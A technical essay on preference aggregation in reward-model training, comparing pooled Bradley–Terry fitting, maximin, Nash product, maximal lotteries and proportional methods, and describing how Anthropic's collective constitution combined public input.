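When the effects of two responses are known with certainty, the Borda order never goes against a unanimous preference between them, because if everyone ranks x above y, x wins more comparisons. But real reward models compute scores from features of the text instead of storing a separate score for every response, and this can make them violate Pareto even when there is no uncertainty. The simplest case is a linear model, where each feature adds a fixed amount per unit to the score. Gölz and colleagues cite work by Ge and co-authors (2024) on which axioms Bradley–Terry fits satisfy in this setting.

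A made-up example with two features, accuracy and length, shows how Pareto can fail. An extra unit of accuracy adds 1 to everyone's utility. An extra unit of length adds 2 for 80 per cent of annotators and subtracts 2 for the other 20 per cent. They make no errors, and they see two kinds of pair equally often:

- The longer response has 1 more unit of length but 1 less unit of accuracy.
- The longer response has 3 more units of length and 1 more unit of accuracy.

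In both cases 80 per cent choose the longer response. Let the reward be t per unit of accuracy and s per unit of length. A reward lead of 1.39 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of being chosen, so a perfect fit needs s − t = 1.39 and 3s + t = 1.39, which gives s = 0.69 and t = −0.69. The reward model penalises accuracy, although every annotator likes accuracy.

The reason is again that the formula describes a single person. Someone with a mild liking for length would choose the longer response more reliably when it was 3 units longer than when it was 1 unit longer. Here the share choosing the longer response stays at 80 per cent because the annotators disagree. The formula can match that only if the extra accuracy in the second pair, which is the only other difference, cancels the extra length.

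If two responses are equally long, everyone would choose the more accurate one, but the reward model scores it lower. The developer can fix this by including such pairs in the training data. In this example, they must make up about 17 per cent of all comparisons before the model stops penalising accuracy.

### What mistakes reveal

Annotators' mistakes can carry information that error-free choices leave out, because people presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so that person i chooses x over y with probability σ(β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))), where β measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer.

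When β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) is small, this probability is close to 1/2 + β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))/4. Averaging over people gives 1/2 plus β/4 times the difference in average utility. A single person whose utilities were the group's averages would choose x about as often, so the fitted scores are roughly β times average utility and rank responses in the same order as the sum of people's utilities.

The table shows how the ranking of our four options changes as choices become more reliable. β is measured per point of utility, and annotators again compare all pairs equally often.

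| β | Chance of choosing the better of two options 10 points apart | Ranking by score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | D, C, B, A |
| 0.05 | 62% | C, B, D, A |
| 0.1 | 73% | C, B, A, D |
| 0.2 | 88% | A, C, B, D |
| 1 | Over 99.9% | A, B, C, D |

D ranks first when β is below about 0.03, C ranks first from there to about 0.11, and A ranks first above that. The ranking therefore moves further from the utilitarian one as annotators become more reliable. In the first row, person 3's 47-point preference for B over A makes them much more likely to choose B than a small preference would. In the last row, persons 1 and 2 choose A over B as reliably as person 3 chooses B over A, so A beats B by two votes to one.

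All this assumes that a point of utility affects everyone's choices by the same amount. In the noisy case, if Ann is just a more careful annotator than Bob, with twice his β, her utilities get twice the weight of his. The pooled labels don't show whether annotators are more careful or have more at stake, which is another form of the problem of matching utility scales.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

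Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. A method with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half the highest possible average utility.

If training can choose any response and the developer draws pairs independently, the distortion of pooling is at most K², where

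K = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

As β approaches 0, K approaches 1, so pooling loses almost nothing, as in the first row of the table. At β = 1, where people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 73 per cent of the time, K² is 1.17, so pooling achieves at least 85 per cent of the best average. At β = 4.6, where they do so 99 per cent of the time, K² is about 5.5 and the guarantee falls to 18 per cent. For large β, the best average in the worst case is at least roughly β times the average that pooling achieves.

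If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below K when there are many responses, and K is 2.34 at β = 4.6. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best response. For example, suppose about 10.5 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for every other response, while everyone else has 0 for a and 0.05 for every other response. At β = 4.6, this is the share at which the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. Yet the average utility is about 0.105 for a and 0.045 for any other response. The labels would look the same whichever response was the best one, so no rule for combining them can find it.

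The pooled Bradley–Terry fit does worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that an alternative, Nash Learning from Human Feedback, has a distortion of exactly K.

Pooling does much worse when training has to keep the language model close to the original one, as developers usually require. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In one example, nearly everyone has a utility of 1 for response c, a little for a, and 0 for b, while a tiny minority has 1 for b and 0 for the others. Almost all comparisons involving a or b are against c. Both nearly always lose, but the minority's choices give b slightly more wins than a, so b scores higher than a. If the original model hardly ever produces c, training can't move the model far enough to reach c and moves it towards b instead, although a has a much higher average utility than b.

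The example works only if annotators compare responses that are very different from those the original model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad pooling can be when the two match. They also prove that if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, there is no limit to the distortion at any given β. The concern also applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from users with very different needs and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

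These are worst cases, and our example with four options is much milder. Even when pooling picks A, average utility is 41.7, or 74 per cent of D's 56.7. Gölz and colleagues also call high average utility necessary but not sufficient.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the utilitarian ranking by changing only the loss. They first analyse the usual loss, assuming linear utilities and normally distributed feature differences. Under these assumptions, the fitted reward points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's preferences, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. People with firm preferences therefore get less weight. For example, someone who picks one response half the time has a variance of 0.25 on that comparison, compared with about 0.01 for someone who picks it 99 per cent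 of the time.

Aouad and colleagues overstate the result when they add that, in the limit, the people who care most are ignored. For very strong preferences, a person's weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of their preference, so the product of the two levels off instead of approaching zero. Someone who cares a hundred times as much as an already decisive person has about the same influence, much as they would in a vote.

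The simplest example has two responses. The first is better by 1 for 70 per cent of people and worse by M for the other 30 per cent. If M is 10, the first response is worse on average by 2.3. But it wins about 51 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, and would do so even if M were a million.

The sign estimator's loss depends only on whether the chosen response has the higher score, not on the size of the gap, so minimizing it makes the scores agree with as many choices as possible. Aouad and colleagues prove that, given enough data, this recovers the order of average utilities if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Symmetry means that for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. These deviations cancel out, so the response with the higher average utility wins more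 than half of its comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in each of 43,834 pairs. The researchers then fitted a linear utility function to the estimates for each person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. The angle between the learned preferences and the true average was 63 degrees with the usual loss and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The share of pairs that the two ranked differently was 12 or 13 per cent with the usual loss and about 8 per cent with the sign estimator.

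The improvement is notable because the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. But they didn't disagree much, as the chances that two of them would prefer a given response differed by only 10 percentage points on average. When Aouad and colleagues artificially exaggerated the differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew.

But more disagreement doesn't help if it is lopsided. In the example with 70 and 30 per cent, the first response wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so the sign estimator picks it too. If annotators make no errors, the estimator also puts A first among our four options, because A wins each of its comparisons by two to one. A's utilities of 60, 60 and 5 are far from symmetric around their average of 41.7. Assuming symmetry excludes the cases that worry critics of majority rule, in which a minority has much more at stake than the majority.

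### Whose labels count

So far, everyone has supplied the same number of labels. The loss counts every comparison equally, so someone who labels more has more influence. If person 3 supplies twice as many labels as each of the others, the labels on every pair of options split evenly and all four scores are 0. If person 3 supplies four times as many, two thirds of the labels on every pair favor the option person 3 prefers, and the scores reverse, with D at 0.53 and A at −0.53.

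This violates anonymity. Suppose persons 1 and 3 swap utilities, while person 3 still supplies four times as many labels as each of the others. Persons 2 and 3 now both prefer A, and together they supply five sixths of the labels, so A comes first instead of D. The developer can correct for this by weighting each label by one divided by the number of labels its annotator supplied. The annotators then count equally, but users and other affected people who label nothing still have no weight.

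In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that, under certain assumptions, the pooled model gives each person the same expected utility as a lottery over annotators. For each question, the lottery picks one of the question's annotators at random, in proportion to how many labels each gave on it, and follows that annotator's choice. The result assumes that utilities are linear in known features, that the model faces the same mix of questions after training as during it, and that the model chooses between two answers with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

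If annotators make no errors and each person's share of the labels is the same on every question, pooling their comparisons is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides everything. Each person's chance of being chosen equals their share of the labels. If the shares are equal, this treats everyone alike, as Taurek's coin toss does with two people.

But the pooled model can be worse for everybody. Suppose Ann and Bob label two yes-or-no questions equally often and without errors. If the model answers yes to the first, Ann gains 10 and Bob loses 1. If it answers yes to the second, Bob gains 10 and Ann loses 1. The labels split evenly on both questions, so the pooled model answers each at random, and Ann and Bob each expect to gain 4.5. A model that always said yes would give each of them 9. So ex ante Pareto fails here as well, even though the model chooses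 between only two answers on each question.

### Pooling and the utilitarian optimum

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider how much total utility would rise or fall if one annotator's labels on one question were given slightly more weight. When pooled training has finished, these effects average out to zero across all the labels, but with the best possible weights for total utility, each effect would have to be zero on its own. So if extra weight on some labels would raise total utility and extra weight on others would lower it, the developer could increase it by moving weight from the second group to the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that weights chosen separately for each annotator and question could make the trained model match the utilitarian one, but finding them requires knowing each person's preferences.

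How much this matters depends on how people disagree. In the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible gain in total utility, because it keeps following a majority's weak preferences over a minority's strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on four sets of real choices, giving each person an equal chance of being the dictator. The majority margin in the table is the share of people on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side, averaged across questions, so 1 means that everyone agrees.

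| Choices about | Utility lost compared with the utilitarian optimum | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses are substantial but well below the worst case, and they grow as people become more divided. They apply to pooled training only if the labels contain no errors and everyone supplies the same number. Utility is measured relative to a model that answers at random. Each person's utilities come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that person's own choices, so someone who chooses more consistently is treated as having more at stake.

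The data on language model responses came from 2,387 annotators. When choices were highly reliable, some annotators ended up worse off than they would have been with random answers. This happened under pooled training, the random dictatorship and the utilitarian optimum, so replacing pooling with maximizing the sum of utilities would not by itself protect the people who lose most.

Annotators who understand the system may also try to influence it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels are free of errors, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because each label already counts as a full vote for one side. When labels are noisy, an annotator can always gain by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to. Noisy labels bring pooling closer to the sum only because they reveal how strongly people feel, which also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate.

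## Training methods that apply an explicit aggregation rule

A developer who pools labels ends up with something like the Borda count without having chosen it. Researchers have proposed training methods that let the developer choose the rule. Some train a separate reward model for each person or group and combine the rewards by maximin, the Nash product or the sum. Others pool the labels but change the training so that the result follows a voting rule other than Borda.

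### Raising the lowest group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a language model to maximise

(lowest expected reward of any group) − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model back. The "persons" here are groups of annotators. The developer chooses how many groups there are, and an algorithm works out who belongs to which. It assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model makes her choices most probable, refits each reward model to its members' labels, and repeats. Training then keeps finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise it.

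In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the labels favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 acting as the annotators. When two groups supplied equal amounts of data, a single reward model trained on both groups' data correctly predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the other, the model correctly predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.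 Each cell gives the results for the two groups in one pair, with the smaller group second where the sizes differ.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Pooled, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The groups in the maximin runs were equal in size, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. Maximin scores 1 to 8 points higher there, on only 50 test prompts. The much larger gap in the last row is partly due to the unbalanced data.

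Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that pooled training must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group's share of the population shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, but they measure the shortfall against a model trained for that group alone. When groups conflict, no single model, including one trained by maximin, can match all of those benchmarks.

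If only A (60, 60, 5) and D (35, 35, 100) are available and rewards are the same as utilities, the objective ranks a coin toss between them above either option. The lowest utility is 5 under A and 35 under D, while the toss gives expected utilities of 47.5, 47.5 and 52.5, the lowest of which is 47.5. This ranking violates independence, which requires a toss between a better and a worse option to rank between them. If B (52, 52, 52) is also available, the objective selects it, and no lottery over the four options does better.

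The expected reward is also an average over prompts, so a group's high reward on some kinds of question can offset its low reward on others. Once the group with the lowest expected reward can't gain any more, gains to other groups don't raise the objective, which violates the Pareto principle.

A more basic difficulty is that maximin compares utility levels, but the labels leave the zero of each group's reward arbitrary, so something other than the labels has to determine who is worst off. Subtracting 10 from person 3's utility in every option changes none of person 3's choices, but it makes C the option with the highest minimum, and subtracting 30 makes it D.

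The result also depends on how the algorithm groups people. If it put all three people in one group, their reward model would be the pooled one, which would score A highest if the labels were error-free. Maximin protects people from being outvoted by other groups, but not by members of their own group.

*MPO* (2025), which proposes mixing separately aligned models after training, describes maximin training as unstable and computationally intensive.

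### Sum, Nash product and maximin for known parties

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses the sum, the Nash product and maximin in a single framework. The developer knows which party, either an individual or a stakeholder group, gave each label. The method estimates every party's reward function, then chooses the single model that scores best under the selected rule. To guard against errors from limited data, it scores each candidate model by the lowest welfare that is still plausible given the labels.

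In one example, half the population gives responses X, Y and Z utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled labels split evenly on every pair, so they can't identify Y as the compromise. With a separate reward for each half, the Nash product and maximin both rank Y first.

The sum does not single out Y, because all three responses have the same total. Singling out Y therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as on the separate rewards. The other two rules still tie Y with a coin toss between X and Z, since both rules use expected rewards and the toss also gives each half 0.5. Zhong and colleagues consider only models that always give the same response to the same prompt, but such a model could still give X for half of its prompts and Z for the rest.

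Applied to expected rewards, the Nash product also breaks independence in our example. It ranks a lottery with an 8/9 chance of C (50, 50, 60) and a 1/9 chance of D above C for certain, even though it ranks C above D. The product is about 150,550 for the lottery, 150,000 for C and 122,500 for D.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) argued in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for applying the Nash product to what people actually receive in each run of a policy, then averaging over runs. They wanted to avoid counting a policy as fair when it is unfair in every run and the unfairness evens out only on average. Their approach keeps independence and gives up ex ante Pareto, as ex post rules generally do.

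It is also much harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best policy unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The Nash product of expected rewards doesn't have this problem. Their approach also requires memory. For example, an assistant that buys dessert for a household has to know whose favourite it bought last week to tell what would be fair today.

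Zhong and colleagues' main theoretical result is about how much data separate rewards need. They assume that each party's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that all the parties' weights lie in a shared space with only r dimensions. With M parties who each supply n comparisons, the squared error in a party's estimated reward is then roughly proportional to

(r² + dr²/M)/n

ignoring logarithms, compared with d/n if the method learned each party's reward alone. With 4,000 features, 5 shared dimensions and 1,000 parties, the numerator falls from 4,000 to 125. Constants aside, each party could supply about a thirtieth as many comparisons for the same accuracy. This makes it more realistic to treat individuals as the parties, if their preferences really do vary along only a few dimensions.

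The zero is arbitrary here as well. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and acknowledge that a different constant can change which model is best. The Nash product had the same problem earlier, when adding 100 to every utility moved D ahead of C. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't affect maximin, but redefining the zero of a feature does, because it shifts the rewards of parties who care a lot about that feature more than the rewards of others, without changing how any party compares the options.

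All three rules give each party equal weight, which Zhong and colleagues call a normative choice. The rules are anonymous between parties but not necessarily between people. If one party has ten members and another has a thousand, adding their average rewards gives each member of the smaller party a hundred times as much influence as each member of the larger one.

The analysis also assumes that parties report honestly. According to Zhong and colleagues, Kleine Buening and co-authors showed in 2025 that such methods can reward parties for misreporting. Other follow-up work reduced the computation these rules require and extended the framework from fixed parties to preferences that vary with a user's context.

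### Choosing what no other model beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors introduced in 2024, treats training as a game in which two models each give a response. It is unrelated to the Nash product, despite the shared name. A model's payoff is the chance that a randomly drawn judgement favours its response over the other's. The solution is a model that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. Kim, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) that this rule is known in voting theory as maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn described in 1984.

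If one response beats every other response by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the earlier case where three annotators ranked X, Y, Z and two ranked Y, Z, X, it chooses X, whereas pooling chose Y. Among our four options it chooses A, which beats each of the others by two votes to one but has the lowest sum, 125.

The method doesn't need groups, because it learns only what share of judgements favours each option. It treats people equally if they each provide the same number of judgements.

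When majorities run in a circle, the rule randomises, and the result can be worse for everyone than an available option. Suppose three people have these utilities:

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 55 | 0 | 54 |
| Bob | 0 | 100 | 55 | 54 |
| Cait | 55 | 0 | 100 | 54 |

Suppose three people vote on four responses. X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X, and all three beat W, each time by two votes to one. The maximal lottery gives X, Y and Z a one-third chance each, so everyone has an expected utility of 51.7. W would give everyone 54 for certain. The rule therefore violates ex ante Pareto, even though it never chooses a response that everyone ranks below another.

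Kim and colleagues note that maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity, meaning that an option can become less likely because someone moves it up their ranking. Suppose eight people rank X, Y and Z so that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by five to three. Each option then has a one-third chance. If someone who ranked them Z, Y, X moves X above Y, X beats Y by six to two. But X's chance falls to a quarter and Z's rises to a half, because Z beats X and the lottery must give Z more weight to avoid losing to X.

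### Changing the loss to follow another voting rule

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) keeps the usual reward model and replaces its loss. One of the proposed losses approximates Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with as few comparisons as possible. If the chosen response scores t higher than the rejected one, the comparison adds σ(−t/τ) to the loss. As the constant τ shrinks, this term approaches 0 when the scores agree with the annotator and 1 when they disagree. The sign estimator has the same target, although Aouad and colleagues hoped to recover average utility with it.

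An and colleagues' other loss is meant to follow Copeland's rule, which ranks options by head-to-head wins minus losses. It rewards the model for scoring the chosen response above the rejected one, but the reward levels off as the gap grows, and large gaps are penalized. They prove that for any single pair, the response with majority support gets the higher score.

That doesn't show that the loss follows Copeland's rule when there are many responses. Copeland's rule counts every win equally, but this loss sums over comparisons, so a five-to-nil win has more influence than a three-to-two win. If the penalty on gaps is very light, minimising the loss again means minimising disagreements, as in Kemeny's rule. If the penalty is heavy, the scores follow the average margins, which give the Borda order. With the five annotators above, a light penalty puts X first and a heavy one puts Y first.

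An and colleagues ran only synthetic tests, with five to nine options and one score per option, and didn't test language models. They report that the Copeland loss produced the right winner when there was a stable majority but was sensitive to near ties, and that the Kemeny loss came much closer to Kemeny's ranking than the usual loss did.

They call their losses anonymous, but this again holds only if everyone labels equally often. Majorities rank our options A, B, C, D without a cycle, so Copeland and Kemeny both give that order. Switching to either rule still leaves D, the option with the highest total utility, in last place.

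### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues object that pooling and maximal lotteries are both winner-take-all. If 50.1 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, the model always gives that response, and a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the outcome. They want the chance of each response to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Their method groups people by first choice, and lower rankings don't affect a group's share.

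Random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of a randomly drawn person, is exactly proportional. But it requires knowing people's first choices, which can't always be inferred from pairwise labels. If half of the annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y, even though X is the first choice of half the annotators in the first case and of nobody in the second.

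The labels still limit the share of people who can have a given response as their first choice. If only a third of people prefer D to A, no more than a third can have D as their first choice. So Kim and colleagues compare each response with every other response, find the lowest share of people who prefer it in any of those comparisons, and make its probability proportional to that share. The lowest share is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for each of B, C and D. Dividing by their total of 5/3 gives A a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. With only two responses, each response's probability equals the share of people who prefer it.

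| Method | Chances of A, B, C, D | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 60, 60, 5 |
| Random dictatorship | 2/3, 0, 0, 1/3 | 51.7, 51.7, 36.7 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 51.4, 51.4, 44.4 |
| Always B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 52, 52, 52 |

Always choosing B is better for all three people than random dictatorship or Kim and colleagues' method, so both methods violate ex ante Pareto. Kim and colleagues prove that their method is Pareto efficient in a weaker sense, which requires only that the method favour one response over another if everyone prefers the first. This condition doesn't cover comparisons between a lottery and a response that is certain to be chosen.

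One test compared the proportional method with pooling and Nash learning, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the film chosen by pooling to a randomly picked one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for Nash learning and 60 per cent for the proportional method. But under both pooling and Nash learning, at least one group's favourite had no chance of being chosen. Under the proportional method, every group's favourite had at least 49 per cent of the probability proportional to the group's size. A setting can shift probability towards majority winners, but this makes the result less proportional. No method can fully achieve both majority choice and proportionality, because choosing a majority winner for certain leaves no probability for anyone else's favourite.

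The results with language models were more modest. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to name a favourite colour, from ten options, for 1,000 simulated people. The worst-served group got 9 per cent of its proportional share, compared with essentially nothing under Direct Preference Optimization, but the win rate against the original model fell from 86 to 62 per cent. On more realistic prompts labelled by GPT-4.1, the worst-served group's figure rose from 13 to 14 per cent when the groups differed in preferred expertise, and from 38 to 50 per cent when they differed in preferred style.

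The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group that makes up a share w of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. This guarantee is weak, since the limit for a group of 10 per cent is 55 per cent. However, the average gain in the film test was tiny.

### Pareto among principles

Some developers ask judges to compare responses by written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each principle as a voter. Under their version of Pareto, if every principle favours one response over another, that response must get the higher score.

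A linear reward model can violate Pareto, as in the earlier case with accuracy and length. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible models can too. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters, they construct data on which the best fit violates Pareto. In this data, the principles disagree about every comparison except one, which is between two nearly identical responses. Fitting the disputed comparisons takes up all of the model's flexibility, and the best fit gives the higher score to the response that every principle ranks lower.

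With better data, the best linear fit can satisfy Pareto. It does so if voters' utilities are linear in the features and the compared responses differ equally often in every direction, and always by the same amount. For a reward of a given strength, each voter's loss then depends only on how closely the reward's direction matches that of the voter's utility. If the reward penalised something that every voter likes, turning it towards that thing would lower every voter's loss, so it couldn't have been the best fit.

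With the Bradley–Terry loss we can say more. When the chosen response leads by t, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−t)) = log(e^(t/2) + e^(−t/2)) − t/2

Only the second term depends on which response the voter chose, and it is linear. After averaging over all directions, the reward points along the sum of the voters' utility directions, each scaled to the same length. In the earlier example, the ideal data would weight accuracy and length in the ratio 1 to 1.2, the same ratio as in average utility, whereas the lopsided data made the weight on accuracy negative.

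The reward is then a weighted sum of the voters' utilities, so it also satisfies ex ante Pareto. But a voter who cared ten times as much about both features would have the same direction, and so the same influence. The method resembles relative utilitarianism, which also sets everyone's scale by a fixed rule.

Hollender and Kraiczy's guarantee depends on very even data. They show that it can fail if differences are larger in some directions than in others, and they haven't tested it on a real reward model. Even with ideal data, the fit can go against a consistent majority, though they doubt that following the majority is always desirable. When the voters are principles, satisfying Pareto is also little evidence of individualism, because a response can score well on every principle and still be bad for people if the principles leave out something that matters to them.

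### Rules as fair procedures

Defenders of maximal lotteries or random dictatorship can say that they use these rules to make a decision, not to measure overall good. People disagree about what is good for them and about how to compare their gains, but a developer still has to release a model. A vote or a lottery gives everyone an equal say in that decision, and nobody has to claim that the selected option is better than the others. Independence is also less compelling for procedures, because it is a condition on how good prospects are. Diamond rejected it even as a condition on goodness, because he thought it mattered to give people a fair chance.

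The reply works best when people disagree about values. Suppose annotators differ over whether a model should say that eating meat is wrong. To add their utilities, we would have to ask how much each annotator gains when strangers read one answer or the other. That seems to miss what they disagree about, so it is more natural to count each person's judgement once.

The case for voting rules that ignore how much each person has at stake is less convincing when everybody can see the stakes. For example, two people who want a better view could outvote someone who would lose their home. A defender could limit the rules to cases where we know too little to compare the stakes, but identifying those cases requires a rough comparison.

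Random dictatorship also has a problem as a procedure, because before the draw all three people would prefer B to the lottery. Repeating the draw over many prompts doesn't help, because their average utilities approach 51.7, 51.7 and 36.7, all below the 52 that each would get from B. If a procedure is fair because it respects what people want, it should let them replace it when they all agree. A developer could check for this without comparing people's utilities, by asking each person whether they prefer B to the lottery. Pairwise labels on single responses don't contain this information.

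Majority rules have a different weakness. Person 3 loses every contest in our example, and a permanent minority would lose on every prompt. In an election, the losing side can campaign, join a coalition and try again. Annotators usually only pick one of two responses, and most of the people a model affects don't label anything. A training method can count labels like votes without giving people these opportunities, so the defence of a majority rule depends on how the developer collects the labels as well as on the rule itself.

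### Personal models

If each user could have their own model, aggregation might be unnecessary. Persons 1 and 2 would get A and person 3 would get D, so their utilities would be 60, 60 and 100. This is at least as good for everyone as any of the four options, so it is preferable by the Pareto principle, which requires no comparison between people. Other researchers pursue this kind of personalisation by learning a separate reward or model for each user, but Zhong and colleagues distinguish their aim from it.

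Giving different users different responses works when each response affects only the user who asked for it. One person can have short answers and another long ones. But if the four options are rules for moderating a shared forum, person 3 can't have D while the others have A.

Personal models can also leave every user worse off. Suppose Ann and Bob sell similar goods on the same website, and each has a model that will exaggerate on request. An exaggerated advert raises its seller's utility by 2 units and lowers the other seller's by 5. Each does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so both exaggerate and end up 3 units worse off than if neither had. In this case, serving each user perfectly violates ex ante Pareto, because a shared rule against exaggeration would be better for both.

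People other than the user may be affected by a response but have no reward model trained on their own preferences. If a landlord asks for a letter that frightens a tenant into leaving, a reward model trained only on the landlord's preferences gives the tenant's interests no weight. Equal concern requires counting those interests too, which means weighing one person's gain against another's loss. We can do this without giving a veto to everyone who dislikes what other people read if we ask, as we do with preferences about other people's lives, whether the response makes someone else's own life go worse.

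A developer who offers personal models still needs an aggregation rule to set limits on them. Limits on tone and length are easy to set because these seldom matter to anyone but the user. Limits are harder to set when an answer affects other people. Advice about whether to vaccinate a child, for example, affects the parent who asks, the child and the child's classmates, but a personal model would learn only the parent's preferences.

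## How public and stakeholder views are combined into AI systems' principles

Developers often write down the limits on a model's behaviour before they train it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Each company has asked about a thousand people what such a document should say. The respondents' answers conflict in places, so each company has to combine them, partly by formula and partly by staff judgement.

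### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but it left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. On the online platform Polis, participants contributed 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass" each time.

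Polis places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups. In this case it found two. Each statement gets a score called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had already written. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A statement could pass with about 85 per cent agreement in both groups, but not with less than 72 per cent in either. The cut-off had nothing to do with equal concern, since public statements would have needed more support to get in if the staff's constitution had contained fewer ideas.

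Staff judgement mattered at most other stages. The team wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a rule might look like. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions on its own, leaving only 275 statements. Many of those it removed were duplicates or nonsense, but some removals were harder to judge. For example, the moderators rejected a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution can't give a model the means to do so. The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the project, acknowledges that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. A statement's score had no further effect once the statement had passed.

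The procedure also left out statements that divided the two groups, such as one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. Like unanimity rule, this treats both sides alike but gives no answer when they disagree. The model still has to respond when a user raises one of these disagreements, so its other principles and training data will determine what it says.

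Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well on language and maths. But its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the model declining to give an opinion more often. None of these tests measured whether the aggregation was fair. Participants agreed about most statements (the median score was 0.70), so a different rule might have selected many of the same principles. At the time, Claude still used the constitution written by staff.

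### What the Polis score rewards

According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the group-informed consensus score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". It multiplies the groups' rates of agreement with a statement, just as the Nash product multiplies people's utilities. Each group's rate therefore counts equally, whether the group has 100 members or 900.

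| Statement | Agreement in group of 900 | Agreement in group of 100 | Supporters | Score | Lowest agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 20% | 830 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 500 | 0.25 | **50%** |
| R | 100% | 40% | **940** | **0.40** | 40% |
| S | 60% | 60% | 600 | 0.36 | **60%** |

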